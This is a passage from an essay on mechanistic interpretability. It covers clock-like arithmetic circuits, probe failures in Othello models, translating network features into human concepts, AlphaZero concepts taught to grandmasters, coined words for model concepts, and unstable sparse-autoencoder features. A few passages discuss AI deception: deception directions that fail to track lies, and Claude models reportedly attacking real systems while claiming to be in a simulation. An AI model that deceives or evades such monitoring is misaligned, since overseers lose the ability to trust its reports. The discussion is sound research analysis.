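Arithmetic gives an example further from human habits. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 7 + 8 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30% of the possible sums for a clock with 113 numbers. The network eventually got nearly all the other sums right.

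A person would add the two numbers, carrying digits where necessary, and subtract 113 if the total came to 113 or more. The network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. Here is the method for 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees:

1. Replace 7 by the angle 210° and 8 by 240°. Store each as a cosine and a sine: (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8.
2. Combine them with two standard identities:

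$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b = 0.43 - 0.43 = 0$$

$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1$$

3. Score every possible answer $c$ by how closely its angle matches the result, using $\cos(a+b-c)$. The answer 3, at 90°, scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

No step produces the number 15. With a single circle of 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network solves this by using several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, moving from one number to the next covers $k/113$ of a full turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

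Both interventions and patterns in the weights support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output sharply increased its error, while removing every frequency except those five reduced it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 could each be described almost entirely by a single frequency.

These neurons sort numbers in a way that no ordinary concept does. At frequency 14, moving up by 8 covers 112/113 of a turn, almost back to the start, while moving up by 4 covers about half a turn. So a neuron with this frequency that is active for 0 is also active for 8, 16 and 24 but not for 4 or 12. This is close to sorting numbers by their remainder after division by 8, but the pattern slowly drifts because 8 doesn't divide 113. The network needs these slightly drifting groups to get its sums right, so the exceptions to a label like "multiples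 of 8" aren't errors.

Later studies found the method in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, which combines positions on circles with a position along a line, and add by rotating in much the same way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a network that works with images of numbers instead of symbols. This network also learns periodic features and combines them using the same identities.

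### Why a failed probe proves little

Li and colleagues' linear probes failed even though the colour of every disc was recoverable from the activations. A simplified model shows why. Write $s = +1$ if a disc is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours", and $t = +1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black whenever $s$ and $t$ are equal:

| About to move | Disc is | $s$ | $t$ | Colour |
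|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | black |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |
| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | white |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | white |

Suppose the activations hold $s$ and $t$ as two separate directions. A linear probe can only compute $w_1 s + w_2 t + b$ and call the disc black if the result is positive. In the two black cases, the results are $w_1 + w_2 + b$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b$. Both must be positive, so their sum, $2b$, must be positive. In the two white cases, both results must be negative, and their sum is also $2b$. Since $2b$ cannot be both positive and negative, no linear probe can get all four cases right. However, a nonlinear probe can still work out the colour from the same activations by multiplying $s$ and $t$.

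A failed linear probe therefore shows that the network doesn't store the human concept as a direction. The network may still contain the information, and we may be able to compute the concept from features that divide the world differently. Nanda and colleagues describe their Othello result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

Researchers had a similar experience with multiplication. Earlier studies had looked for waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime and found every frequency present at once, with no clear structure. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, suspected that they had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. There is a way of relabelling numbers that turns multiplication into addition, much as ordinary logarithms do. Modulo 7, for example, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

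| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can write both as powers of 3 and add the exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

Nguyen trained a network to multiply modulo 113. When the numbers were analysed in their usual order, none of the network's 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at one frequency, but 496 did when the numbers were ordered as successive powers of one number. The network was adding on circles where 2 sits next to 6. From the first analysis alone, these neurons would have seemed to fail to refer, because they responded to numbers with nothing visible in common.

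High scores can mislead as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, meaning the accuracy that simple facts about the input already allow. For Othello, Garg built a predictor that used which player had placed each disc, and when, but never turned any disc over. It classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, while a linear probe on the model managed only 74%. So the linear black-and-white score, although well above chance, is no evidence that the model keeps track of which discs have changed colour. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%. Garg expresses this as the share of the available room that the probe recovers,

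$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

which came to 92%. By the same standard, some well-known probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a chatbot's activations add little. They score between 94% and 98%, but a classifier that sees only the words of the conversation scores between 92% and 98%.

### What a translation has to preserve

In the Othello and arithmetic cases, researchers found that the network's scheme differed from a human one, and they found a translation between the two. These cases and the dispute over phlogiston suggest three conditions for an adequate translation, though nobody has established them as a standard.

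A translation of the features into human concepts should preserve predictions, so that someone who reads the features through it can say what the network will output. A long table of inputs and outputs would also allow this without explaining the features, so a translation should preserve relations too. In Othello, "mine" and "yours" swap across the whole board after every move, because the other player is now about to move. An adequate translation has to include that swap as well as the state of each square. Similarly, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that a separate probe for every square can recover the board but doesn't capture that squares and colours are distinct concepts. Finally, a translation should preserve the effects of interventions. If it implies that a change to the activations puts my disc on a square, the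 model's moves should become those that are legal with my disc there.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) applied all three kinds of test. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and Iago, a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. Probes for the two games pointed in unrelated directions, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After they applied the single rotation that best aligned one set of directions with the other, the similarity rose to 0.98.

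Newman's problem should make us suspicious of this kind of match, because researchers who can choose any rotation will find some agreement between almost any two sets of directions. Chawla and colleagues found that random directions reached 0.68 after the best rotation. We should therefore compare 0.98 with 0.68 rather than 0.03, and the match is still far better than chance.

The researchers rotated the network's activations partway through an ordinary game. After a rotation at any layer but the last, the network predicted the corresponding moves in Iago almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it did much worse than random guessing. They also tested interventions on pairs of games with different rules. One pair matched ordinary Othello with a game in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from ordinary Othello changed the model's predictions in that game nearly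 as well as the game's own directions did, although the two sets of directions had a similarity of only about 0.67 before rotation.

None of the three conditions requires a match for every item. "Mine" has no single translation into colours, because it means "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's. Phlogiston chemistry also lacks a match for every item, since "gives up phlogiston" has a modern counterpart but "phlogiston" has none. But we can translate "mine" once we know whose turn it is, whereas we can't work out which substance phlogiston was from any further information about a reaction.

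A good translation can also cover only part of what a network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game onwards, Othello-GPT often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the complete board right. It may use a simpler method when few squares are empty, since most of those are likely to be legal moves. Changing the directions that represent the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore still uses the board at that stage, but it may also use another method.

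### Whether agreement between models is evidence

A division is less likely to be an accident of one network's training if several separately trained networks learn it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the Othello result with other language models, and Chawla and colleagues regard the result as robust across architectures and training setups. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), even networks with one layer and one attention head represent the board linearly.

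How much agreement we find depends on how closely we look. Researchers soon found that some networks do modular addition by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They named this method the "pizza" and the rotation method the "clock". One network can contain both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are two versions of one more abstract method. In both, each neuron responds to a roughly evenly spaced group of numbers, like 0, 8, 16 and 24 above, and the network finds the answer by combining groups that contain it. They confirmed this in networks of different types and depths. Nguyen found the logarithmic method in about 80% of training runs, but with different frequencies each time. The agreement is therefore good evidence that arranging numbers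 on circles suits the task, but it is no evidence that the task favours the group containing 0, 8, 16 and 24 over another.

The most ambitious claim about agreement is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as text and images. In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić replied with the *Aristotelian* hypothesis, after correcting the usual similarity measures for model size. With this correction, the evidence that models come to share one overall arrangement was substantially weaker, but the models' representations still matched in which items are close neighbours.

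The correction matters for the same reason as the score of 0.68 for random directions, which is that a similarity score can be high for reasons unrelated to what the models learned. Suppose two models each list the five items closest to "coffee" and share four of them. They agree locally about coffee, but they may still disagree overall, for example about whether drinks as a group lie nearer to medicines or to furniture. If Gröger and colleagues are right, agreement between models supports the claim that narrow groupings such as coffee drinks reflect something outside any one model. It gives much less support to the claim that models share the long directions across the whole space that researchers usually call features.

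Models may agree perfectly on a division because it exists in the world, but also because they share an architecture, a training method or a body of text. Chemists across Europe agreed about phlogiston for decades, partly because they had learned from one another's books. Two language models trained only on those books would probably agree about it too. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models learned from sources that don't share the same errors, so a match between a text model and a model trained on photographs would tell us more than a match between two text models. That evidence is weaker if the photograph model also learned from captions written by people whose words helped train the text model.

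Pierucci and colleagues add that models could agree on a way of dividing the world that people can't understand or adequately describe.

### Which side is the phlogiston?

When a feature and a human concept don't match, researchers usually treat the feature as wrong. Sometimes the concept is wrong instead. An ancient astronomer who counted the Sun as a planet, for example, would have called an accurate planet feature faulty.

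Often neither side is at fault. Black and white are perfectly good categories for describing an Othello board, and a spectator needs them to follow a game. They are just less convenient for finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues give a similar example from physics. The gravitational force between two bodies is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Suppose a network that calculates this force contains a neuron whose activity equals $r^2$. We could say that it represents distance in a distorted form, or that it represents the square of the distance exactly. The second description fits the law better, but nobody would conclude that distance doesn't exist.

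A mismatch with a model's feature is not enough reason to revise a human concept. Chemists gave up phlogiston because a rival theory explained more, not merely because it sorted things differently. For a feature to count against a human concept, its division should help people predict things they can check without the model. For instance, if a feature in a medical model split one disease into two, and patients in the two groups responded differently to treatment, doctors would have reason to revise the diagnosis. A language model's success at predicting text is weaker evidence, because a division can help predict what people write without marking any difference in the things they write about.

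Without such a check, it would be easy to excuse every failure. Someone could defend the deception directions that followed the wording of denials by saying that they divide replies better than people do. Even if that were true, a monitor couldn't use the directions to find lies unless researchers could translate them into human concepts, as they translated "mine" into "black" by taking into account whose turn it was.

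## Features for which humans may have no concept

Researchers could translate "mine" into "black" because they already had the concepts of colours and turns. A model might also have features that nobody can put into words. People may have no word for what such a feature tracks but would recognise it at once, as English speakers had no word for "doomscrolling" until they needed one. They may lack the concept but could learn it with effort, as students learn the concept of entropy. Or the concept may be one that no human could ever grasp, as a dog will never grasp prime numbers, though a missing word is very weak evidence of this.

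### Learning a language without translating it

Thomas Kuhn called two theories *incommensurable* if we cannot state both in a common vocabulary without loss. The word comes from geometry, where no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. In a 1983 essay, Kuhn applied the idea to phlogiston chemistry. Chemists learned the words "phlogiston", "element" and "principle" together, each partly through the others, and no set of modern words divides substances in the same way. Kuhn thought the problem was local, since most of the words two theories share keep their meanings.

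Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam objected that historians can explain in modern English what the old chemists meant, so translation must be possible. Kuhn replied that learning a language is different from translating it. Children learn their first language without translating it. A historian learns to use "phlogiston" as Stahl's followers did, then teaches readers to use it by describing cases where those chemists applied it.

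Kuhn didn't count Kitcher's treatment of phlogiston chemistry as translation. If we replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" in some sentences and with nothing in others, readers can no longer see why Priestley thought he was discussing one thing throughout.

One can infer from Kuhn's reply that researchers might learn to use a feature even if they can't translate it into existing words. They would have learned it if they could predict when it will be active and what the model will then do. But historians have senses and memories similar to those of the eighteenth-century chemists they study, whereas a feature may depend on small differences among thousands of numbers. People may not be able to learn to recognise those differences.

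### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define terms for this problem. They write $C_M$ for the concepts a machine can understand and $C_H$ for those its human interpreter can. Some machine concepts are outside $C_H$ only because nobody has explained them yet. The *alien concepts*, $C_A$, are those that matter to the model's computation but that no explanation could make comprehensible to humans:

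$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

We can always explain how a network reached its output by listing every multiplication it performed on the input, but this complete account wouldn't help anyone understand the network better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore expect a good explanation to be short. Its length should grow more slowly than the network's number of parameters and should not depend on how many inputs the network can handle.

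They then propose the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle assumes that people have as much time as they need, as well as memory aids and good explanations. Under these conditions, people could learn the machine's concepts, whether or not they already share them.

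Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. By analogy, perhaps minds above some threshold can understand whatever other such minds understand. But simulating a system doesn't require understanding it. A person with enough paper and several thousand years could work through all of a language model's arithmetic without learning why the model produced a particular word.

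Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture and give no argument that it is true. They also leave the relevant class of intelligences undefined, so nobody can test the strong form yet. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form holds, which is a reason to hope the weak form is true but not evidence that it is. Even if it is true, it might not cover the behaviour that a safety researcher most needs to understand.

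Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that features refer to things in the world, whether or not we have concepts for those things. They apply Putnam's argument from miracles to networks, claiming that a network's success on new data would be a miracle unless its internal representations corresponded to something real. Laudan's examples count against this argument as much as they do against the original, since phlogiston chemistry also made successful new predictions, though phlogiston does not exist. The argument is stronger when Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use it to support researchers' explanations of a network, because an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer, including after interventions, has passed many separate tests.

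### Finding a feature before understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues call a model's representation a *xeno-representation* if no adequate human concept corresponds to it. They suggest looking for one by three signs:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing it has specific effects on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to label it give weak or conflicting results, although the structure itself stays the same.

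Researchers might have missed features for which humans have no concept because of how they search for features. A probe for sentiment can only find something related to sentiment, and researchers usually judge even the results of sparse autoencoders by whether people can label them. Published features mostly match human concepts, but this is weak evidence about the remaining features.

The lack of a label is a weak sign that humans have no concept for a feature, because it shows only that people have not found a label so far. Before Nguyen reordered the numbers, the neurons that multiplied modulo 113 would probably have shown all three signs, even though people already had the concept needed to explain them.

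Pierucci and colleagues present no confirmed xeno-representation. They say that their examples are hypothetical, and some would be easy to describe, such as a feature that makes distant words share a letter. They also discuss cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems while stating that they were in a simulation, but they warn against reading these as evidence of a xeno-representation. The cases show only that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour.

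### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model has more possible internal distinctions than people can describe. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all states that one layer of a network could be in. Any property of these states picks out a subset of $\mathcal{Z}$, namely the states that have the property. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. We can therefore list all possible descriptions, starting with the shortest.
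2. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, no list contains all of its subsets. Suppose someone offers such a list. Choose a sequence of different states $z_1, z_2, z_3, \dots$ and form a new set that contains $z_i$ exactly when the $i$-th set on the list does not. The new set differs from every set on the list.
3. So there are more subsets than descriptions, and some subsets have no description.

The proof is valid, but nearly all of these subsets are arbitrary collections of states. The same proof shows that nobody can describe some sets of temperatures, but we don't conclude that thermometers track those sets. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only evidence can show which subsets a trained model uses.

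Even if humans have no concept for a feature of a trained network, the set of states it picks out has a finite description. The network consists of a finite list of weights and a finite program, so we can describe the set by writing down the weights, the program and the level of activity that counts as active.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, $N$, and $2^N$ subsets of them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the difficulty is then the length of the descriptions. For example, ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states and about $10^{308}$ subsets of those states. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows only about $10^{143}$ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost no subset has a description that short. But this is again a fact about all subsets, and training doesn't choose among them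 at random. It may favour the few that are simple, so we have to examine trained models to find out whether they use distinctions that people can't describe briefly.

### Patterns in photographs that people do not see

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers use patterns that people don't notice. Let $f(x)$ be the strength of a pattern in an image $x$, and let $y$ be $+1$ if the image shows a cat and $-1$ if it doesn't. The pattern is useful for recognising cats if

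$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

and it is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A useful pattern in a picture is called *non-robust* if changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice can reverse it.

To test whether classifiers rely on such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed photographs so that a trained classifier put them in the wrong class. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog until the classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs from ten classes. It was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they always gave the pictures of one class the label of the next, so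 a network that relied on what people can see in the pictures would consistently choose the wrong class. The network trained on these pictures still got about 44% right. It could only have learned to do this from the slight changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns are real kinds that people have overlooked or artefacts of the way networks process images. An artefact can still be informative. A lens flare isn't part of the scene, but we can infer from it that there was a bright light near the edge of the picture. Buckner connects the question of whether the patterns are real to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Every emerald examined so far is green, but every one is also "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. A category can therefore fit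 all the existing evidence and still be useless for predicting new cases.

Researchers can look for artefacts by testing whether the patterns help networks that learn differently. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of images. This suggests that many of these patterns are shortcuts suited to one kind of training. People are also somewhat sensitive to them. In the same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very small.

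In 2022, before writing about functional concept proxies, Boge argued that scientists may not know what a network has learned from the data, in addition to not knowing how it computes its answers. If such a network predicts a new phenomenon, scientists could have a discovery without the concepts they need to explain it. The argument is about what could happen, and it doesn't show that scientists couldn't form those concepts later.

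### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without being given human games or chess concepts, and became much stronger than any human. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked instead for concepts that chess players didn't have and tried to teach them to people.

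Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations without needing human labels. They started with chess positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers tried to find a direction in the activations along which the chosen continuation scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every move, or at least as low if the direction represented something AlphaZero was avoiding. They preferred directions that used as few of the network's units as possible.

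They then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked whether this student chose the same moves as AlphaZero in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested whether a concept was new. They compared activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and as many in human games, and kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

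Four leading grandmasters took part in the human study. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a definition for any concept. If we convert the published percentages into numbers of puzzles, the results are:

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
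|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before teaching and 24 afterwards. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to attack a knight, which invited the opponent to chase the bishop away with a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square where one grandmaster had wanted to move it immediately, but by then the pawn's advance had weakened the opponent's position. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before teaching and two afterwards.

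The improvement is encouraging, but the study can't show exactly what the grandmasters learned. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general preferences, such as caring less about losing a pawn. Schut and colleagues checked for this in the student networks by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those networks improved less. They report no such comparison for the grandmasters. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before teaching but not in a later puzzle for the same concept, and Schut and colleagues concluded that this player hadn't learned the concept.

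The concepts were also partly familiar. Players already knew that provoking a pawn can weaken a position, and Schut and colleagues found links between AlphaZero's concepts and familiar ones such as control of space. They say that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn some of a machine's concepts with effort. The researchers couldn't have found a concept that nobody can learn, because they kept only teachable ones. The concepts they discarded weren't necessarily alien, since many may have applied to only one position.

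### New words for a model's concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that researchers coin new words for machine concepts. Its example is a unit in a 2017 language model that OpenAI called the "sentiment neuron". If researchers had given the unit a new name, they would have been less likely to assume that it matched the human concept of sentiment. A new name would also have left open whether the "coffee" feature that responded to coffins was about coffee.

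One objection to coining new words is that we can describe any concept in words we already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use. We could talk about houses without the word "house", but it would be tedious, and we couldn't easily form words such as "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it concerns concepts that people can already describe. Hewitt and colleagues also say that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that a new word is useful only if the learner can grasp the concept.

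One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, the model Gemma scored its own answers, and researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely [new word]" answers, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not [new word]" answers.

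Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven properties of answers, such as being short, flattering or wrong. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and measured how much of the difference between ordinary answers and the training examples it reproduced:

$$\frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

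The average was 92%. Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what each word meant and tested its replies by putting them in the prompt in place of the word. For a word trained on one-sentence answers, the model gave "lack" as one synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym looks like a mistake. It also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because the models, unlike people, treat it as a request for brevity.

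Longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, reproducing 83% of the difference on average. But another model wrote those descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire that used the new word, so they may partly reflect how Gemma behaved rather than what it reported about the word. One-word synonyms did much worse, and some may be left over from the existing word whose numbers the researchers used as a starting point. For example, they started from "single" when training a word for answers that use "like" very often. Gemma's synonyms for that new word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none reproduced more than 5% of the difference.

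### Whether pointing at a feature is enough

A researcher could name feature 12,007 in a sparse autoencoder "zorp". Pierucci and colleagues say that coordinates or an experimental procedure can give such a name a stable referent. They are right, but the name then refers to the pattern inside the model. Similarly, archaeologists have numbered the signs of Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete, and can use the numbers to identify a sign without knowing what it means.

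The researcher could instead say that "zorp" refers to whatever item 12,007 is about. If the item is about something, the word refers to it, even if nobody knows what it is. Astronomers could similarly refer to the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus, now called Neptune, before anyone had seen it. But this method still relies on a description, though a minimal one. If the item is about nothing, the word refers to nothing, and introducing the word does not tell us whether the item is about anything.

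A third method avoids descriptions by showing people examples on which the feature is active and saying "call this kind of thing zorp". This is like naming platinum from contact with a sample, and it raises the same *qua* problem, because the examples belong to more than one kind. For example, one-sentence answers are also short, so a word taught from them could mean "in one sentence" or "brief". We could find out which by asking for a single sentence of 200 words.

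Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained another word on answers to which Gemini gives a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can understand that description, but they would struggle to recognise such answers by reading them. When Gemma received the new word, 67% of its answers had the property, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. But 63% of the answers were also short, so the word might partly have meant "short", though it can't have meant only that. When the researchers asked for answers that also contained many numbers, just 4% were short, but the share with the intended property also fell, from 67% to 24%.

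Examples can sometimes fix a reference without a description, but only if the learner generalizes from them correctly. The grandmasters could do this to some extent because they already saw positions in terms of space, threats and weak pawns. People who learned "zorp" from a list of passages might each notice something different. To test this, researchers could teach the word to several people from the same examples and ask them to sort new ones. If they agree with one another and with the feature, they have probably learned what it tracks. If they agree only with one another, they have learned a different concept from the same examples. If they don't agree at all, the feature may not refer to anything. But they may instead need better examples, more time or a different teacher, so a failed lesson can't show that humans are unable to learn the concept.

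## Whether the word "feature" itself picks anything out

A researcher who names item 12,007 "zorp" has named one item in one sparse autoencoder (SAE). A second SAE, trained on the same activations from different random starting values, might contain nothing like it. If so, the second SAE may have failed to capture something in the model, the item may be a by-product of the first SAE's training, or the two SAEs may have divided the same thing in different ways.

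Researchers observe a network's activations and outputs, and posit features to explain how it gets from one to the other. "Feature" is therefore a theoretical term, as "phlogiston" was. According to Williams and colleagues, a core but not universal working assumption of the field is that features are the basic components of neural networks. If that assumption is wrong, the label "coffee" could fail because the model has no such component for it to describe.

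The word "feature" also covers several kinds of thing. Joshi and colleagues list single neurons, directions, items in an SAE's dictionary, and parts of the circuits that produce particular behaviours. These have in common only that they are inside the model and that researchers can intervene on them.

### The strong feature hypothesis

There is good evidence that networks store many properties as directions, including the state of an Othello board. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the much broader claim that a network's whole computation consists of operations on discrete features, each with a single meaning that people could name. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many researchers have hoped to make such a list, which might allow them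 to check that a model will never lie. Perhaps few people would defend the full hypothesis, but the plan to list every feature depends on it.

One difficulty is deciding what would go on a list of a model's features. "Dog" and "greyhound" could be two features, or "greyhound" could be a variation on "dog". Some parts of a computation also have no meaning that we could find by reading passages of text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, but the count isn't about anything in the program's input or output.

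A system can also hold information that no single part of it carries. If AlphaZero prefers a chess move because the positions that follow turned out better over a long search, it knows, in some sense, that the move is better, but there may be no place inside it where we could read the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge *tacit* and argued that some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that needed a stored rule for everything would also need a rule for applying each rule, and so on.

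A model could similarly deceive people through many small habits, none of which anyone would label "deception". DeLeeuw and colleagues found that deception features mostly stayed inactive while models lied, which leaves this possibility open. A complete list of features might therefore leave out something important, though none of this shows how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

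*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones).

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of the model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting values. Each SAE had 32,768 items. Every item has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They paired the items to make the two sets as similar as possible, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between directions:

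$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|}$$

An item counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less). Only 42% of the items were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, and SAEs with about 131,000 items, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the items in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

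Many of the unshared items had good labels. For example, one SAE had an item for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the item was active. The item's partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

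Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 items, and calculated how often each item in one SAE reappeared in the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more}}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of items were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%). These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used a stricter definition of a match and larger dictionaries. They also found that larger dictionaries agree less.

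Removing the stable items from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable items, which were active less often. The unstable items also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable items.

But taken together, the unstable items from one SAE covered nearly the same region of the activation space as those from another, so they were not just noise. Each SAE divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data made from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs recovered them almost perfectly in every run. The other twenty lay in a single plane, and the items that SAEs found there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Since all 100 features were real, disagreement between SAEs may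 only show that SAEs can't recover the features, not that none exist.

SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced few stable items, but automatic labels could still score well. Reappearance is therefore better evidence than a good label that an item reflects something the model learned.

### Splitting and absorption

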